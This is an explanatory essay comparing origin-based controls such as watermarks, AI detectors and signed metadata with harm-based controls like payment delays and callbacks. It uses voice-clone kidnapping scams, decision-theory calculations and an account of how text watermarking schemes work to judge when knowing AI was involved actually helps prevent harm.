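# When knowing that AI was involved helps prevent harm, and when it does not

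## Controls aimed at origin and controls aimed at harm

Generative AI systems produce text, images, speech and video that people often cannot tell from human work. Newer systems also carry out tasks, such as writing and running software. Criminals and propagandists use these systems too, and defenders have responded with two kinds of measures. Some try to establish whether AI made or did something, such as hidden marks in generated content, software that looks for signs of AI authorship, and signed records of a file's history. Others target the harm itself and work the same whether or not AI was involved. For example, a bank holds a suspicious transfer, a DNA manufacturer checks an order before filling it, or a software company fixes a flaw that an intruder could use. People describe both kinds as protection against AI, so they are easy to confuse.

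### One call and four ways to stop it

One morning in May 2026, Deborah Del Mastro of Martinez, California, answered a call from an unknown number. A man said that a Mexican drug cartel had kidnapped her 37-year-old daughter, then played what sounded like the daughter panicking and apologising. Del Mastro followed his orders for five hours. She wired $5,400 to Mexico from several locations, then went to the grocery store where the caller had said her daughter would be released. Nobody was there, so she rang her daughter, who had been at work the whole time. Del Mastro does not expect to get the money back (Arshad, *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping*, 2026).

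Several things could have stopped this. A detector on her phone could have flagged the sobbing voice as synthetic. If the company behind the cloning software had watermarked the audio, a phone with the right key could have read the watermark and warned her. She could have hung up and called her daughter's usual number at the start of the five hours instead of the end. Or the money-transfer company could have held the payment until the afternoon.

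The detector and the watermark are origin-based controls, which depend on knowing whether AI produced some content or carried out some action. The callback and the delayed payment are harm-based controls, which act on the harmful event or its effects, whether a person or an AI is behind it. For example, a callback would have exposed a skilled human mimic as quickly as it exposed the clone.

In practice, defenders often do not know whether AI was involved. Foran (2026), in *‘It sounded like my brother’*, describes how Angie McCaw, an Ontario woman, gave a courier $12,250 in cash. A caller who sounded like her brother said he had caused a car accident, and a second caller, posing as his lawyer, said he would spend the night in jail without bail money. Foran presents voice cloning as the likely method but not an established one. Whether the voice was cloned made no difference to how McCaw discovered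 the fraud. She rang her brother, and he had no idea what she was talking about. In a survey by Gallup and the Stop Scams Alliance, cited by Arshad, 12% of reported scams involved AI or a deepfake. The true share may be higher because victims do not always realise that AI was used. On the reported figure, though, a control that catches only synthetic content would miss about seven in eight scams.

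Both stories count against harm-based controls, because both women paid before making the call that exposed the fraud. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, already advises people in *Examples of Family Emergency Scams* not to trust the voice, to hang up, and to call a number they know is right. A frightened parent would find that advice hard to follow when a stranger has forbidden them to speak to anyone. A warning on the screen in the first minute, if it were reliable, would have reached Del Mastro when she needed it. A payment delay has a different advantage, in that it does not rely on the victim's judgment.

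### The tools that supply facts about origin

In *AI Watermarking*, Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) point out that public debate sometimes uses the term "AI watermarking" for quite different techniques. Strictly, a watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a system adds to content while generating it, and that whoever holds the key can read. Signed metadata is a cryptographically signed record, attached to a file, that describes how the file was made and edited. The main standard is C2PA, also called Content Credentials. An AI detector is software that estimates whether AI made a piece of content by examining only the content, without a watermark key.

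A process label shows viewers how someone made the content ("AI-generated"), and a harm label warns them that it may mislead or is false ("Misleading"). The company that runs a model and offers it to users keeps provider records of their activity, including accounts and requests. *Detecting AI fingerprints* (Srinivasan, 2024) describes a proposal for these records to also include a searchable store of everything the model has generated.

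Some useful measures belong to neither kind of control. Consumer Reports tested six voice-cloning products in 2025 and found that four let its researchers clone a voice from public recordings, with no check on the speaker's consent beyond a checkbox. A real consent check would restrict the tool. It would not require detecting whether a voice was synthetic, since the company selling the clone already knows that, and it would happen before anyone received a call in the cloned voice.

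*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) classifies measures by where they act along this path. "Avoidance" inhibits dangerous uses of a capability that is already available, "defence" blocks or reduces the first harm once a dangerous use has occurred, and "remedy" limits the later damage. The consent check is avoidance, the delayed transfer is defence, and a refund to Del Mastro would be remedy.

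### The 2023 labelling framework

The distinction between origin and harm owes much to a debate about labels. In November 2023, with bills on AI labelling before legislators in the United States and elsewhere, a group at MIT published a policy brief on what such labels should do. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2023), in *Labeling AI-Generated Content*, argued that anyone designing a label must first settle what it is for, and they separated two goals. The "process-based" goal is to tell viewers how someone created or edited a piece of content, while taking no position on its consequences. The "impact-based" goal is to make it less likely that content deceives people, whatever tool its maker used. The brief crosses the two questions, with examples along these lines:

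| | Made with AI | Made without AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Misleading** | A generated video of an event that never happened | Real footage, spliced so as to appear out of context |
| **Not misleading** | A family photo from which an algorithm has removed strangers | A photo with its brightness adjusted |

A process label belongs on everything in the left-hand column, and a harm label on everything in the top row. Both apply only in the top-left cell, which holds harmful content made with AI. Much of the demand for AI labels comes from worry about that cell, but a process label also applies to the harmless family photo and not to the spliced footage, which may do just as much damage.

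A label's design should depend on its goal. Wittenberg and colleagues argue that a process label should be neutral in tone and should probably not affect how prominently a platform shows a post, because many posts that carry it will be innocent or even useful. A label for misleading content should sound like a warning, and the platform should perhaps also show the post less prominently. A platform that labels a post "AI-generated" and then demotes it is confusing the two goals.

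The brief lists reasons to prefer process labels: openness about how content was made may be worth having for its own sake, platforms may find it easier and less contentious to establish how someone made a video than whether it is true, and a public that distrusts fact-checkers may accept a neutral description more readily than a verdict. The argument that process is easier to establish is the weakest, because the brief itself acknowledges that detectors give probabilities and that people who mean harm are unlikely to declare their use of AI.

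*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up study, renamed the second goal "harm-based" and tested both sorts of label on misleading AI images. The same split applies well beyond labels, as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued for email in *AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 essay in AI Snake Oil. They observed that a phishing email is an ordinary email that mentions a deadline and asks the reader to open something. The malicious part is the attachment or the web page behind the link, and scanners and lists of bad addresses catch that part whether a person or a language model wrote the message. They concluded that defences should sit mainly where attackers put AI output to use.

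### Who can use a fact about origin

Whether it helps to know that AI made something depends on who learns it. That could be the person who sees or hears the content, a gatekeeper who filters it, an investigator who traces it afterwards, or the provider who can fix or shut off its source.

The recipient needs a quick answer that is hard to misread, but detection technology tends to give a probability. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (Susser, Thickstun and Vidan, 2026) gives the example of a professor who hears that an essay has a 68% likelihood of containing synthetic text and concludes, too confidently, that the student cheated. For Del Mastro, a simple "this voice is probably synthetic" would have been valuable, because a kidnapped daughter has no reason to speak through a cloning program. Knowing the origin nearly settles whether the story is true in such a case, but it rarely does for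 a news photograph or an essay.

Gatekeepers include social media platforms, mail filters, journals and banks. They handle large volumes, so they can learn something about a million items from a signal too weak to judge one. Susser and colleagues think watermarks are best at this, and compare it to testing wastewater for disease. A university that learns how much of its students' work comes from AI can change how it sets assessments without accusing anyone. But a gatekeeper can act only on what it handles. The firm that wired Del Mastro's money handled a payment and had no recording of the call, so even a sturdy watermark in the audio would have been no use to it.

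Knowing only that a voice was synthetic does little to help an investigator. The Martinez police, who are investigating the case, would gain much more from knowing which product made the clone and which customer ordered it. Watermarks in audio, images or video can in principle carry this information, though Susser and colleagues warn that a watermark that identifies an account is also a surveillance tool.

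A provider already knows that its own model's output came from AI, but it has to learn of the harm before it can search its records and close the account. AI Snake Oil considers this a far easier technical problem than building a model that refuses every bad request, because an analyst can look at hundreds of queries together and treat an attack that has happened as evidence of intent. A provider cannot do this with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run outside its maker's view.

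### The case for marking origin and the case against

Until recently a familiar voice was good evidence of who was speaking, and a realistic video was fair evidence that something had happened. People and institutions came to rely on these signals, but inexpensive synthesis tools have made them less reliable. Supporters of origin marking want to restore a reliable signal. Visar Berisha, whose team was among the winners of an FTC contest for ideas against voice cloning, called for technology "to establish a chain of trust that a voice is authentically human". The team's proposal uses sensors in the recording device to measure signals from the speaker's throat and mouth, then embeds proof of human origin in the audio. *Comment of the Federal Trade Commission* (2024) describes the contest, in which other winners proposed detectors, or slight distortions that make a recording hard to clone. A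 swindler using his own voice would still pass a test of human origin. The FTC concluded that "there is no single solution".

Institutions have their own reasons to want AI content marked. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) suggests that marking could break the cycle of false accusations in art and education, where people now have no good way to settle whether someone used AI. Since August 2026 EU law has required providers to mark AI-generated content, and OpenAI and Anthropic have followed Google in adopting watermarks. Supporters of marking can accept that some marks will be removed. Srinivasan's goal is to make evasion harder, so that most content from popular models is identifiable, and Susser and colleagues add that stripping marks at scale is laborious even for skilled attackers.

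Opponents reply that marks fall on the wrong people. A teacher who animates medical data with an AI tool gets the label, while a propagandist picks a tool that leaves no mark, or lies without AI. Germani and Spitale (2026), in *Beyond "AI-Generated" Labels*, argue that such labels stigmatise honest work and make unlabelled content seem more credible than it is. They note that disinformation depends on intent to deceive, which a mark does not show. Lisinska, in *Watermarking in Images Will Not Solve AI-Generated Content Abuse*, goes further and argues that harm would remain even if the technology worked. A fake nude image still humiliates its subject when everyone can see that it is fake, and people who want to believe a false story will often believe it despite the label.

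Lisinska's argument is strong for the fake nude but weak for the ransom call, which did harm only because a mother believed the voice was real. The strength of the objection that marks miss attackers also depends on which tools the attackers use. A compulsory mark could reach scammers who rely on commercial cloning products like those Consumer Reports tested, but not scammers who run an open-weight model at home.

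The two camps agree more than their slogans suggest. Germani and Spitale accept that watermarks can help platforms against bots and spam, where there is no honest author to stigmatise. Lisinska ends by recommending ways to trace the history of all digital content, AI-generated or not, which is close to the purpose of signed metadata. Srinivasan wants watermarking but expects it to be of limited use when the stakes are high, the decision is quick and the adversary can choose an unmarked model, all of which can be true of a ransom call.

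## When a fact about origin changes a defender's decision

Knowing that the voice was synthetic would have helped Deborah Del Mastro far more than knowing that a news photograph is synthetic helps someone looking at it. Gleichauf and Geer (2024) asked in *Digital Watermarks Are Not Ready for Large Language Models*, "what sort of decision support does a probability of machine authorship actually provide?" Decision theory gives a way to answer that question case by case and to quantify the answer.

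### What a fact is worth

Ronald Howard, an American engineer who helped to found the field of decision analysis, described the method in 1966. He imagined a construction company bidding for a contract that goes to the lowest bidder. The company would pay well to learn its rivals' lowest bid, because it could then bid just below that figure, or stay out if the figure was below its own costs. It would pay nothing for news that left its bid where it was. A piece of information is worth the improvement it brings by changing what someone does:

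*value of a signal = expected value of the best action after seeing the signal − expected value of the best action without it*

In symbols, with *a* for the action, *s* for the signal and *U* for how well things turn out:

V = E_s [ max_a E(U | a, s) ] − max_a E(U | a)

The first term averages over all the signals that might arrive, because a defender has to decide whether to buy a detector before knowing what it will show. If the same action is best whatever the signal shows, the two terms are equal and even a signal that is never wrong has no value.

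A defender deciding whether to block something needs to know how likely harm is and how bad each kind of mistake would be. Doctors reason in the same way. *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, a paper on medical tests, gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. At 20% the odds are four to one against cancer, so his choice implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. In general, if missing a harmful case is *c* times as bad as blocking a harmless one, blocking is the better choice when the probability of harm is above 1/(1 + *c*).

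### A perfect detector that is worth nothing

Take an invented mail filter that handles 100,000 messages, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. AI wrote 30% of the fraudulent messages and 20% of the honest ones. A missed fraud costs 9 units and a blocked honest message costs 1, so blocking pays only when the chance of fraud is above 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. Now add a detector that never makes a mistake about who wrote what:

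| | Fraudulent | Honest | Chance of fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI wrote it** | 300 | 19,800 | 1.5% |
| **A person wrote it** | 700 | 79,200 | 0.9% |

The AI messages are riskier, but 1.5% is still far below 10%, so the filter should let both groups through. It would have done the same without the detector, so the detector adds no value here, even though it is perfectly accurate. Blocking all the AI messages would prevent 2,700 units of fraud but cause 19,800 units of other harm.

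That result depends on what the filter can do. Suppose it could hold a message until the sender confirmed it through another channel, and this stopped every fraud while causing each honest sender only 0.1 in harm. Checking a message would then be worthwhile if its chance of being fraud were above 1.1%. The AI messages are above that threshold and the others are below it, so the filter should check only the AI messages. This prevents 2,700 in harm from fraud and causes 1,980 in harm to honest senders, so the detector is now worth 720.

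If the check's burden falls further, to 0.05 per honest sender, checking is worthwhile when a message has more than about a 0.6% chance of being harmful. The filter should then check every message, for a net gain of 4,050. The detector again adds nothing, as with any origin-based control when a harm-based control is light enough to use on everyone.

A real filter also has other evidence, such as the sender's address and the links in the message. A message with an odd link might already have an 8% chance of being fraudulent. If, among messages like that one, fraudulent ones are 1.5 times as likely as honest ones to be written by AI, learning that AI wrote it raises the chance to about 11.5%, and the filter should block it. So the detector can change the decision for messages already close to the threshold for blocking, but not for the great majority, which are far from it.

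### A flawed detector that is worth having

A hypothetical bank checks 10,000 applicants on live video before opening their accounts. One hundred are fraudsters, and 60 of those use synthetic faces. No genuine applicant does. Mistakes cost the same as before. The bank's detector catches all 60 synthetic faces but wrongly flags 99 of the 9,900 genuine applicants, or 1%.

Refusing every applicant the detector flags saves the bank 540 and costs it 99, a net gain of 441. About 38% of flagged applicants are fraudsters, and refusing an applicant saves money on average once the chance of fraud exceeds 10%. Without the detector, the bank would have put every applicant's chance of fraud at 1% and accepted them all.

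This detector is less accurate than the one in the mail filter but worth far more, because many honest people write with AI, while an honest applicant has no reason to show the bank a synthetic face. The gain would disappear if the detector wrongly flagged more than about 5.5% of genuine applicants, or if synthetic faces became rare. If 10 fraudsters used them instead of 60, the same detector would save 90 and cost 99. It also does nothing to stop the 40 fraudsters who don't use synthetic faces.

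Gleichauf and Geer think that a probability of AI authorship may be good enough in education, where the stakes are lower, but not in most national security work. Weighing the harm from misses against the harm from false alarms only partly supports their view. If a miss would do great harm and a false alarm would do little, the threshold for acting falls, and even a weak signal can be worth having. A weak signal is least useful when false alarms are also very harmful, as when an analyst might dismiss a genuine document as a forgery.

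### Three tests for an origin signal

The formula and the two examples lead to three tests that any origin-based control has to pass.

AI use passes the *separation test* if it separates harmful cases from harmless ones well enough to change the best action for some of them, or if it calls for a different response to a case that is already plainly harmful. Sexual images of children can meet the second condition without the first. A platform should remove them whatever their origin, but origin matters a great deal to what the police do next, because a photograph of a real child means there may be a victim to find.

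To pass the *timing test*, a signal must reach someone who can act on it before the decision is made. A watermark in the ransom call would have failed this test, because the company that wired the money never handled the audio. Sometimes the right organisation has the content but cannot read the watermark, so the watermark cannot affect its decision. Fernandez (2025) reported in *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* that the music generator Suno was watermarking its songs, but no platform, including Spotify and YouTube, checked for the watermark. Each company was developing its own method, and nobody was responsible for detection.

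The *evasion test* requires that the signal still work when people try to hide. In decision theory, free information can never make a decision worse on average, since the decision-maker can always ignore it. This result assumes, as *The Value of Knowledge* points out, that observing something does not change it. That is a safe assumption about a tumour, but fraudsters adapt. If all 60 switch to software that the detector misses, the bank goes on turning away 99 genuine applicants and stops none of the fraudsters. It could switch the detector off, but only if it notices the problem, and a successful fraudster has no reason to report it. Gleichauf and Geer cite a relevant principle from computer security, "no silent failure", which means that a defender should be able to tell when someone gets past a defence.

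### When only honest users keep the mark

A mark that fails the evasion test can be worse than no mark. If every AI tool marked what it wrote in the earlier example of 100,000 messages, the 19,800 honest messages would keep their marks because their senders have no reason to remove them, but the 300 fraudsters would remove theirs.

Now none of the marked messages is fraudulent, while about 1.25% of the unmarked ones are (1,000 of 80,200). A reader who trusts unmarked messages more than marked ones is trusting the riskier group. A filter that blocked marked mail would stop 19,800 honest messages and no fraud. If the filter instead treated the mark as a good sign, fraudsters would start to keep or forge it.

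Partial marking can cause the same confusion. Gleichauf and Geer note that once someone removes a visible signature from a document, nobody can tell it apart from one that never had a signature. Germani and Spitale's worry about unlabelled content applies here too. Fernandez also warns of a "rebound effect" in which labels draw undue attention to whatever the system missed.

This problem is much smaller when honest people want the mark and would notice if it were missing. *Securing the Future of GenAI* (2024) gives the example of legal documents. Someone who strips the mark from a forged contract gains nothing, because the other party expects to find one. The designer then has to prevent only forged marks, and the paper adds that ordinary metadata can serve the same purpose. Such a mark authenticates a document's source without requiring anyone to detect AI.

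### An upper limit on prevention

Even a control that passes all three tests can prevent only part of the harm. A simple product gives the limit:

*share of harm prevented ≤ share involving AI × share of that marked × share of marked cases detected × share of detections that stop the harm*

Suppose that 30% of fraud involves AI, that half of the AI material carries a mark, that defenders detect 80% of the marks, and that detection stops the fraud 40% of the time. Detecting marks then stops 0.30 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.4, or 4.8%, of all fraud. If a control uses an AI detector that needs no mark, the 0.5 becomes 1.

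Improving the detection technology may not help much. A detector that read every mark correctly would raise the number of frauds prevented from 48 to 60. Getting warnings to people who can act on them, so that detection stops the fraud 80% of the time, would instead raise it to 96. A payment delay that stopped 5% of all frauds, whether or not AI wrote the messages, would prevent 50, slightly more than the original 48.

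The share of harm involving AI is the hardest limit to change, because the defender does not control it. If it were 12%, the share of reported scams in the Gallup survey, the example would give 1.9%. The share may be even lower for misleading posts. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media is classed as AI-generated. If that figure is right, even perfect marking and detection could deal with only about one such post in a hundred. The figure could be too low, since people miss good fakes, and a few AI posts might do far more damage than average. The formula should therefore use AI's share of the damage, which nobody has measured well.

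The limit also overstates the benefit of origin-based controls, because it leaves out the downsides of false alarms and counts a fraud as prevented even if the fraudster tries again the next day without AI.

### How much harm AI adds

AI can be involved in a harm that would have happened without it. A scammer who drafts messages with a chatbot, for example, might have written them himself a few years ago. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for assessing the marginal risk of open-weight models, which is how much they raise the risk of deliberate misuse beyond what closed models or older tools such as web search already allow.

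Kapoor and colleagues propose a method with six steps. An analyst identifies the threat and the likely attackers, describes the risk that existed beforehand, and describes the defences already in place. The analyst then presents evidence that the models add risk, estimates how easily defences could adapt, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. The researchers checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete.

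A February 2024 paper on open-weight models found that the risk they add differs from harm to harm. It judged that they added little risk in the automated search for software flaws, partly because attackers and defenders had both used such tools for years. It explicitly assumed, among other things, that the balance between attack and defence would not shift dramatically as models improved. Models have improved enormously since, so that judgement needs to be reassessed. The paper found considerable added risk for sexual images made without the subject's consent, because a model tuned to one person's likeness lets people without editing skills make images that used to take work in Photoshop.

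High marginal risk does not by itself justify an origin-based control. A platform should take down a sexual image that its subject never agreed to, whether AI or Photoshop produced it. Kapoor and colleagues point to defences that act on distribution, such as Stop NCII, a nonprofit that coordinates removal of known images across platforms.

Low marginal risk weakens the case for a control aimed at AI use. If AI adds little to what attackers could already do, they lose little by giving it up. Suppose AI assisted 300 of 1,000 frauds, and 200 of those 300 would have happened anyway by other means. A control that drove every fraudster away from AI would then prevent 100 frauds in the long run, or 10% of the total, even though AI was involved in 30%.

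The main objection to reasoning from marginal risk concerns the choice of baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) found that AI developers compare their models with human performance, earlier states of the world, their own previous models and competitors' models. It warns of a "boiling frog" effect, in which total risk climbs while no single comparison looks alarming. For example, if ten successive releases each raise fraud losses by 5%, losses end up 63% higher. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* considers marginal risk a sensible approach in general, but describes company policies that let a developer relax its safeguards once a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones.

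*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* asks developers to state whether they are comparing a new model with a world without modern AI or with the riskiest models already available. The comparison with a world without AI is more useful for judging an origin-based control, because it approximates how much harm would remain if attackers couldn't use AI. Estimating that level requires good data on how often AI is involved, but Bengio and colleagues found that reliable statistics on harm from fake content are lacking. A fact about origin could be valuable to a regulator even where it is useless to a filter. For example, a regulator that learned from a careful sample that AI was behind 5% of fraud, rather than 60%, might well spend its budget differently.

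### Marks that stop only casual misuse

Supporters of marking can answer that most misuse may not come from experts. A student or a small-time scammer may never think to remove a watermark. *Securing the Future of GenAI* offers some support for using weak marks. It accepts that attacks requiring few resources make watermarks much less reliable when the false positive rate is held at 1%, but still sees uses for them where resistance to attackers is not critical. For example, marks could discourage people from copying personal photos or help developers keep AI output out of their training data. They may also survive where removing them would require edits that do not suit the attacker's purpose.

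How much marking helps depends on who causes the losses. Suppose that casual users commit 200 of the 300 AI-assisted frauds and leave the marks on, while experts commit the other 100 and remove them. With the same rates of detection and response as before, marking stops 64 frauds, or 6.4% of the 1,000. But if experts steal ten times as much per fraud as everyone else, stopping those 64 prevents only 3.4% of the losses.

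Casual users can also avoid a watermark by using a copy of the software that someone more expert has modified. Fernandez notes that anyone could disable the watermark in the source code of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator released in 2022, by commenting out a single line. Marks should therefore last longer on tools that run only on the provider's computers, where users cannot edit the code.

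Watermarked content is easier to detect when an account posts a lot of it. Fernandez observes that detection often means pooling evidence from many submissions by one account. If each attempt to remove the watermark from a post independently succeeds 90% of the time, the chance that 50 posts all come out clean is about 0.5%. A careless operator running a large network of fake accounts would struggle to avoid detection. The separation test still applies to whatever the platform finds, because fifty AI-generated posts are damning if the account claims to be an eyewitness reporter but ordinary if its owner makes AI art.

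## Watermarks and signed metadata

The calculations above took a mark's detection rate as given. The rate for a text watermark depends mostly on how long the passage is and how much the model's wording could have varied. The rate for signed metadata depends on whether the record stays with the file and whether anyone reads it.

### How a model hides a pattern in its words

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word, and 200 tokens make roughly 150 English words. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example "The weather today was cold and". The next word could easily be "overcast" or "grey", and readers will rarely care which.

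A watermark replaces the random pick with one that only looks random:

1. The model works out the probabilities of the possible next tokens, as usual.
2. The software combines a secret key with the last few tokens to produce a number, called a seed.
3. The seed gives every candidate token a score. The scores look random, but the same key and the same preceding tokens always produce the same scores.
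4. The software chooses among the likely tokens in a way that favours high scores.
5. Later, someone with the key recalculates the scores for a passage and tests whether they are higher than chance would explain.

The scores depend on the preceding words, so "grey" might score well in one sentence and badly in the next. A reader therefore can't find the watermark by looking for words the model overuses. Anthropic compares the method to a game of Monopoly in which players take their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling dice. The game feels the same to the players, but someone with a list of the moves could later check it against pi.

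*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) describes the best-known version, SynthID-Text. Google DeepMind developed it for the Gemini chatbot, and Anthropic adopted a version for Claude in August 2026. SynthID-Text carries out the fourth step as a knockout tournament.

In a three-round tournament, the software draws eight candidate tokens according to the model's probabilities, so a likely token can appear several times. Three scoring functions each give every token a 0 or a 1, using a seed derived from the key and the previous four tokens. The software pairs the candidates and keeps the one in each pair with the higher score on the first function, breaking ties at random. It repeats this for the four winners with the second function, and for the last two with the third. The final winner becomes the next token in the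 text.

The evidence comes from how often tokens score 1. In text written without the key, a token scores 1 on any given function about half the time. When two different tokens are matched, the winner scores 1 three times in four, because it scores 0 only if both tokens do. When two copies of the same token are matched, the winner still scores 1 only half the time. Suppose "grey" and "overcast" are the only possible words and are equally likely. Half of the first-round matches will then be between different words, so across many such choices the winners score 1 about 62.5% of the time instead of 50%.

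To test a passage, the detector averages these scores over every token and every round:

*score = (sum of all the 0s and 1s) / (number of rounds × number of tokens)*

Text without the watermark should score about 0.5 on average, and watermarked text should score higher. Each extra round adds evidence but reduces the variety among the candidates, so later rounds contribute less. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds. The detector doesn't need to run the language model or see the original prompt, so checking takes little compute.

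The watermark has little effect on quality. Both words in a match are drawn from the model's own probabilities, and neither scores higher on average over many seeds, so "grey" appears about as often as it would have anyway. Google DeepMind tested this on about 20 million Gemini responses, some watermarked and some not. Users' thumbs-up rates for the two groups differed by 0.01%, which was not statistically significant. However, Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that the method makes responses to the same prompt somewhat less varied.

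### Why short passages are hard to check

An earlier and simpler method makes it easier to see why length matters. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed using the seed to divide the vocabulary at random into two lists before each token. In the simplest case each list contains half of the vocabulary, and the software favours tokens on the "green" list. Someone writing without the key should choose green tokens about half the time, so a detector counts them and asks how surprising the total is:

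*z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4)*

Here *G* is the number of green tokens and *T* is the total number of tokens. The top of the fraction is the excess of green tokens over the expected half, and the bottom is the standard deviation, which measures how much the count usually varies by chance.

| | Longer passage | Shorter passage |
|---|---|---|
| **Tokens** | 200 | 40 |
| **Green tokens** | 130 (65%) | 26 (65%) |
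| **Expected by chance** | 100 | 20 |
| **Standard deviation** | 7.1 | 3.2 |
| **z** | 4.2 | 1.9 |

The share of green tokens is the same in both passages, but only the longer one is strong evidence of a watermark. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest a z-score threshold of 4, which text without the watermark would pass only about three times in 100,000. Such text would reach 1.9 about three times in 100. If a platform checked a million human-written posts, a threshold of 4 would produce about 30 false alarms, and a threshold of 1.9 would produce about 29,000.

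Doubling *z* takes four times as much text. If 65% of its tokens are green, a passage needs about 180 tokens, or roughly 135 words, to reach a *z* of 4. Many scam texts and social media posts are shorter than that. Unmarked text can also have a green majority by luck. *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (Puccetti, 2026), a study for the European Commission, includes an unwatermarked passage about turtles in which 51 of 91 tokens were green. Its *z* was 1.15, so the detector correctly did not flag it.

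Detection of newer watermarks still depends on the length of the text. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports OpenAI's test results for textGrain, the watermark the company announced for ChatGPT in October. At a 1% false positive rate, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token psychology passages and about 95% of 400-token ones. That rate is more than 300 times the rate at Kirchenbauer's threshold, and a platform that needed fewer false positives would miss more watermarked text.

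### Why facts, code and light edits carry little signal

A watermark can be added only where several words would do equally well. After "2 + 2 =", nearly every candidate in the tournament is "4", so the scores have almost no effect on which word is chosen. Anthropic gives the example of the title of Isaac Newton's *Principia*, where the only correct next word is "Mathematica". A watermark that forced a different word would introduce an error.

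Kirchenbauer and colleagues first considered a strict rule under which the model could use only green tokens. This would make detection easy, since 16 green tokens in a row already give a *z* of 4, but it would sometimes stop the model from writing "Obama" after "Barack". Their practical version makes green tokens modestly more likely, which can change the choice between two good words but can't displace a near-certain one. In a test on news-style passages of 200 tokens, the detector found 98.4% of the watermarked ones. All the passages it missed were in the most predictable quarter of the sample, where the model had the least freedom to choose its words.

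Code is also hard to watermark, because replacing one term with another may break the program. The watermark can still appear in programmers' comments and in arbitrarily chosen names. An AI-written phishing email will therefore usually carry a stronger watermark than an AI-written program of the same length. OpenAI also found detection rates "substantially lower" for mathematics than for psychology.

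If someone asks Claude to correct only the grammar of an essay, nearly all the words remain the writer's. The watermark can appear only in the corrections, and there may be too few of them for it to be detected. The watermark also becomes harder to detect when a person revises AI text. In OpenAI's tests, detection fell to 17% once a quarter of the words had changed. An honest writer who uses ChatGPT for a first draft could easily change that much without thinking about the watermark.

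Text watermarking may become harder as models improve. Dathathri and colleagues note that the next word tends to be more predictable in larger or more advanced models, which leaves fewer word choices for encoding a watermark. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking and detection as "early technologies with significant limitations".

### What a positive result means

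If a text carries Claude's watermark, Claude was probably involved in producing it. Anthropic says that the watermark can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that it heavily edited. For example, a researcher might write an article in Polish and ask Claude to translate it. Claude chooses every word of the English version, so the article carries a watermark even though the research and the argument are hers. An article that Claude invented from nothing would carry the same kind of watermark.

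The result also doesn't identify the user. Anthropic says neither the watermark nor the key contains anything that could reveal a person, an organisation or a conversation, so tracing text to an account depends on other records. The watermark doesn't show whether the text is true or what its author intended either. It can therefore establish origin fairly well and still fail the separation test described above.

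A negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one. The passage may be too short for the detector, or it may come from an older model or from another company whose watermark uses a different key. Suppose a university checks 1,000 psychology answers of about 150 words each. ChatGPT wrote 500 of them with its watermark switched on, and students wrote the rest. At the rates OpenAI published, the detector would find 400 of the ChatGPT answers and wrongly flag 5 of the students' own. ChatGPT would have written 100 of the 595 unflagged answers, or about one in six. That share would be higher if some students had revised ChatGPT's answers or used a different model.

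A positive result in this example would be right about 99% of the time, but only because half of the answers came from ChatGPT. If ChatGPT had written just 10 of the 1,000, the detector would find 8 and wrongly flag about 10 others. Determined users can also remove or forge marks, and output from open-weight models may carry none.

### How signed metadata works

Images, audio and video can carry watermarks too, in small changes to the pixels or the sound. They can also carry signed metadata, which is stored with the file and leaves the picture or sound unchanged. Under the C2PA standard, a program that creates an image attaches a record that can include which tool made the image, when, and whether AI was involved. The record also contains a short code calculated from the image, which links it to that image.

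The program then signs the record with a private key. *On-Device Watermarking* (Kherraz, 2025) compares this to the system that lets a browser check that a website is genuine. An organisation called a certificate authority verifies the signer's identity and vouches for a matching public key. Anyone can use that public key to check who signed the record and detect any later change to the record or the image, even to a single pixel.

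Most published photos are handled by several people or organizations, so the standard allows for a chain of records. A photographer's camera might sign the original, a news agency might crop it and sign a second record, and a newspaper might resize it and sign a third. A reader could follow the chain back to the camera, but the camera's signature no longer matches the edited image on the newspaper's site. The reader has to trust the later signers or compare the published image with the original.

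A valid signature proves who made a statement about the file, but not that the statement is true. Kherraz points out that an authoritarian government could sign its own propaganda, and that people who distrust a government might still believe that an image it signed was AI-generated. A signature is most useful when the viewer already has reason to trust the signer, as with a photo from a news agency they know.

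Signed metadata also fails differently from a watermark. If someone alters the record, the check gives an error. But if a platform strips the metadata when it processes an upload, the image looks the same as one that never had a record. Gleichauf and Geer warned about this kind of silent failure. Text copied out of a chatbot also loses any file metadata.

Puccetti finds that signed metadata is hard to forge but easy to lose, while a watermark that survives editing is easier to forge. Some companies therefore use both. Since May 2026, OpenAI has added Google's SynthID watermark to its images alongside C2PA records, so an image that loses its metadata may still have a readable watermark. Anthropic watermarks Claude's text and attaches C2PA records to supported files. Puccetti recommends this combination for general-purpose text generators, but warns that it does not remove either method's weaknesses.

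### Signing real recordings in the camera

Kherraz proposes that devices mark authentic recordings as they capture them. He thinks researchers have been wrong to concentrate on marking AI-generated content, because marking all of it would require nearly every model provider in the world to cooperate, and some would always have a reason to refuse.

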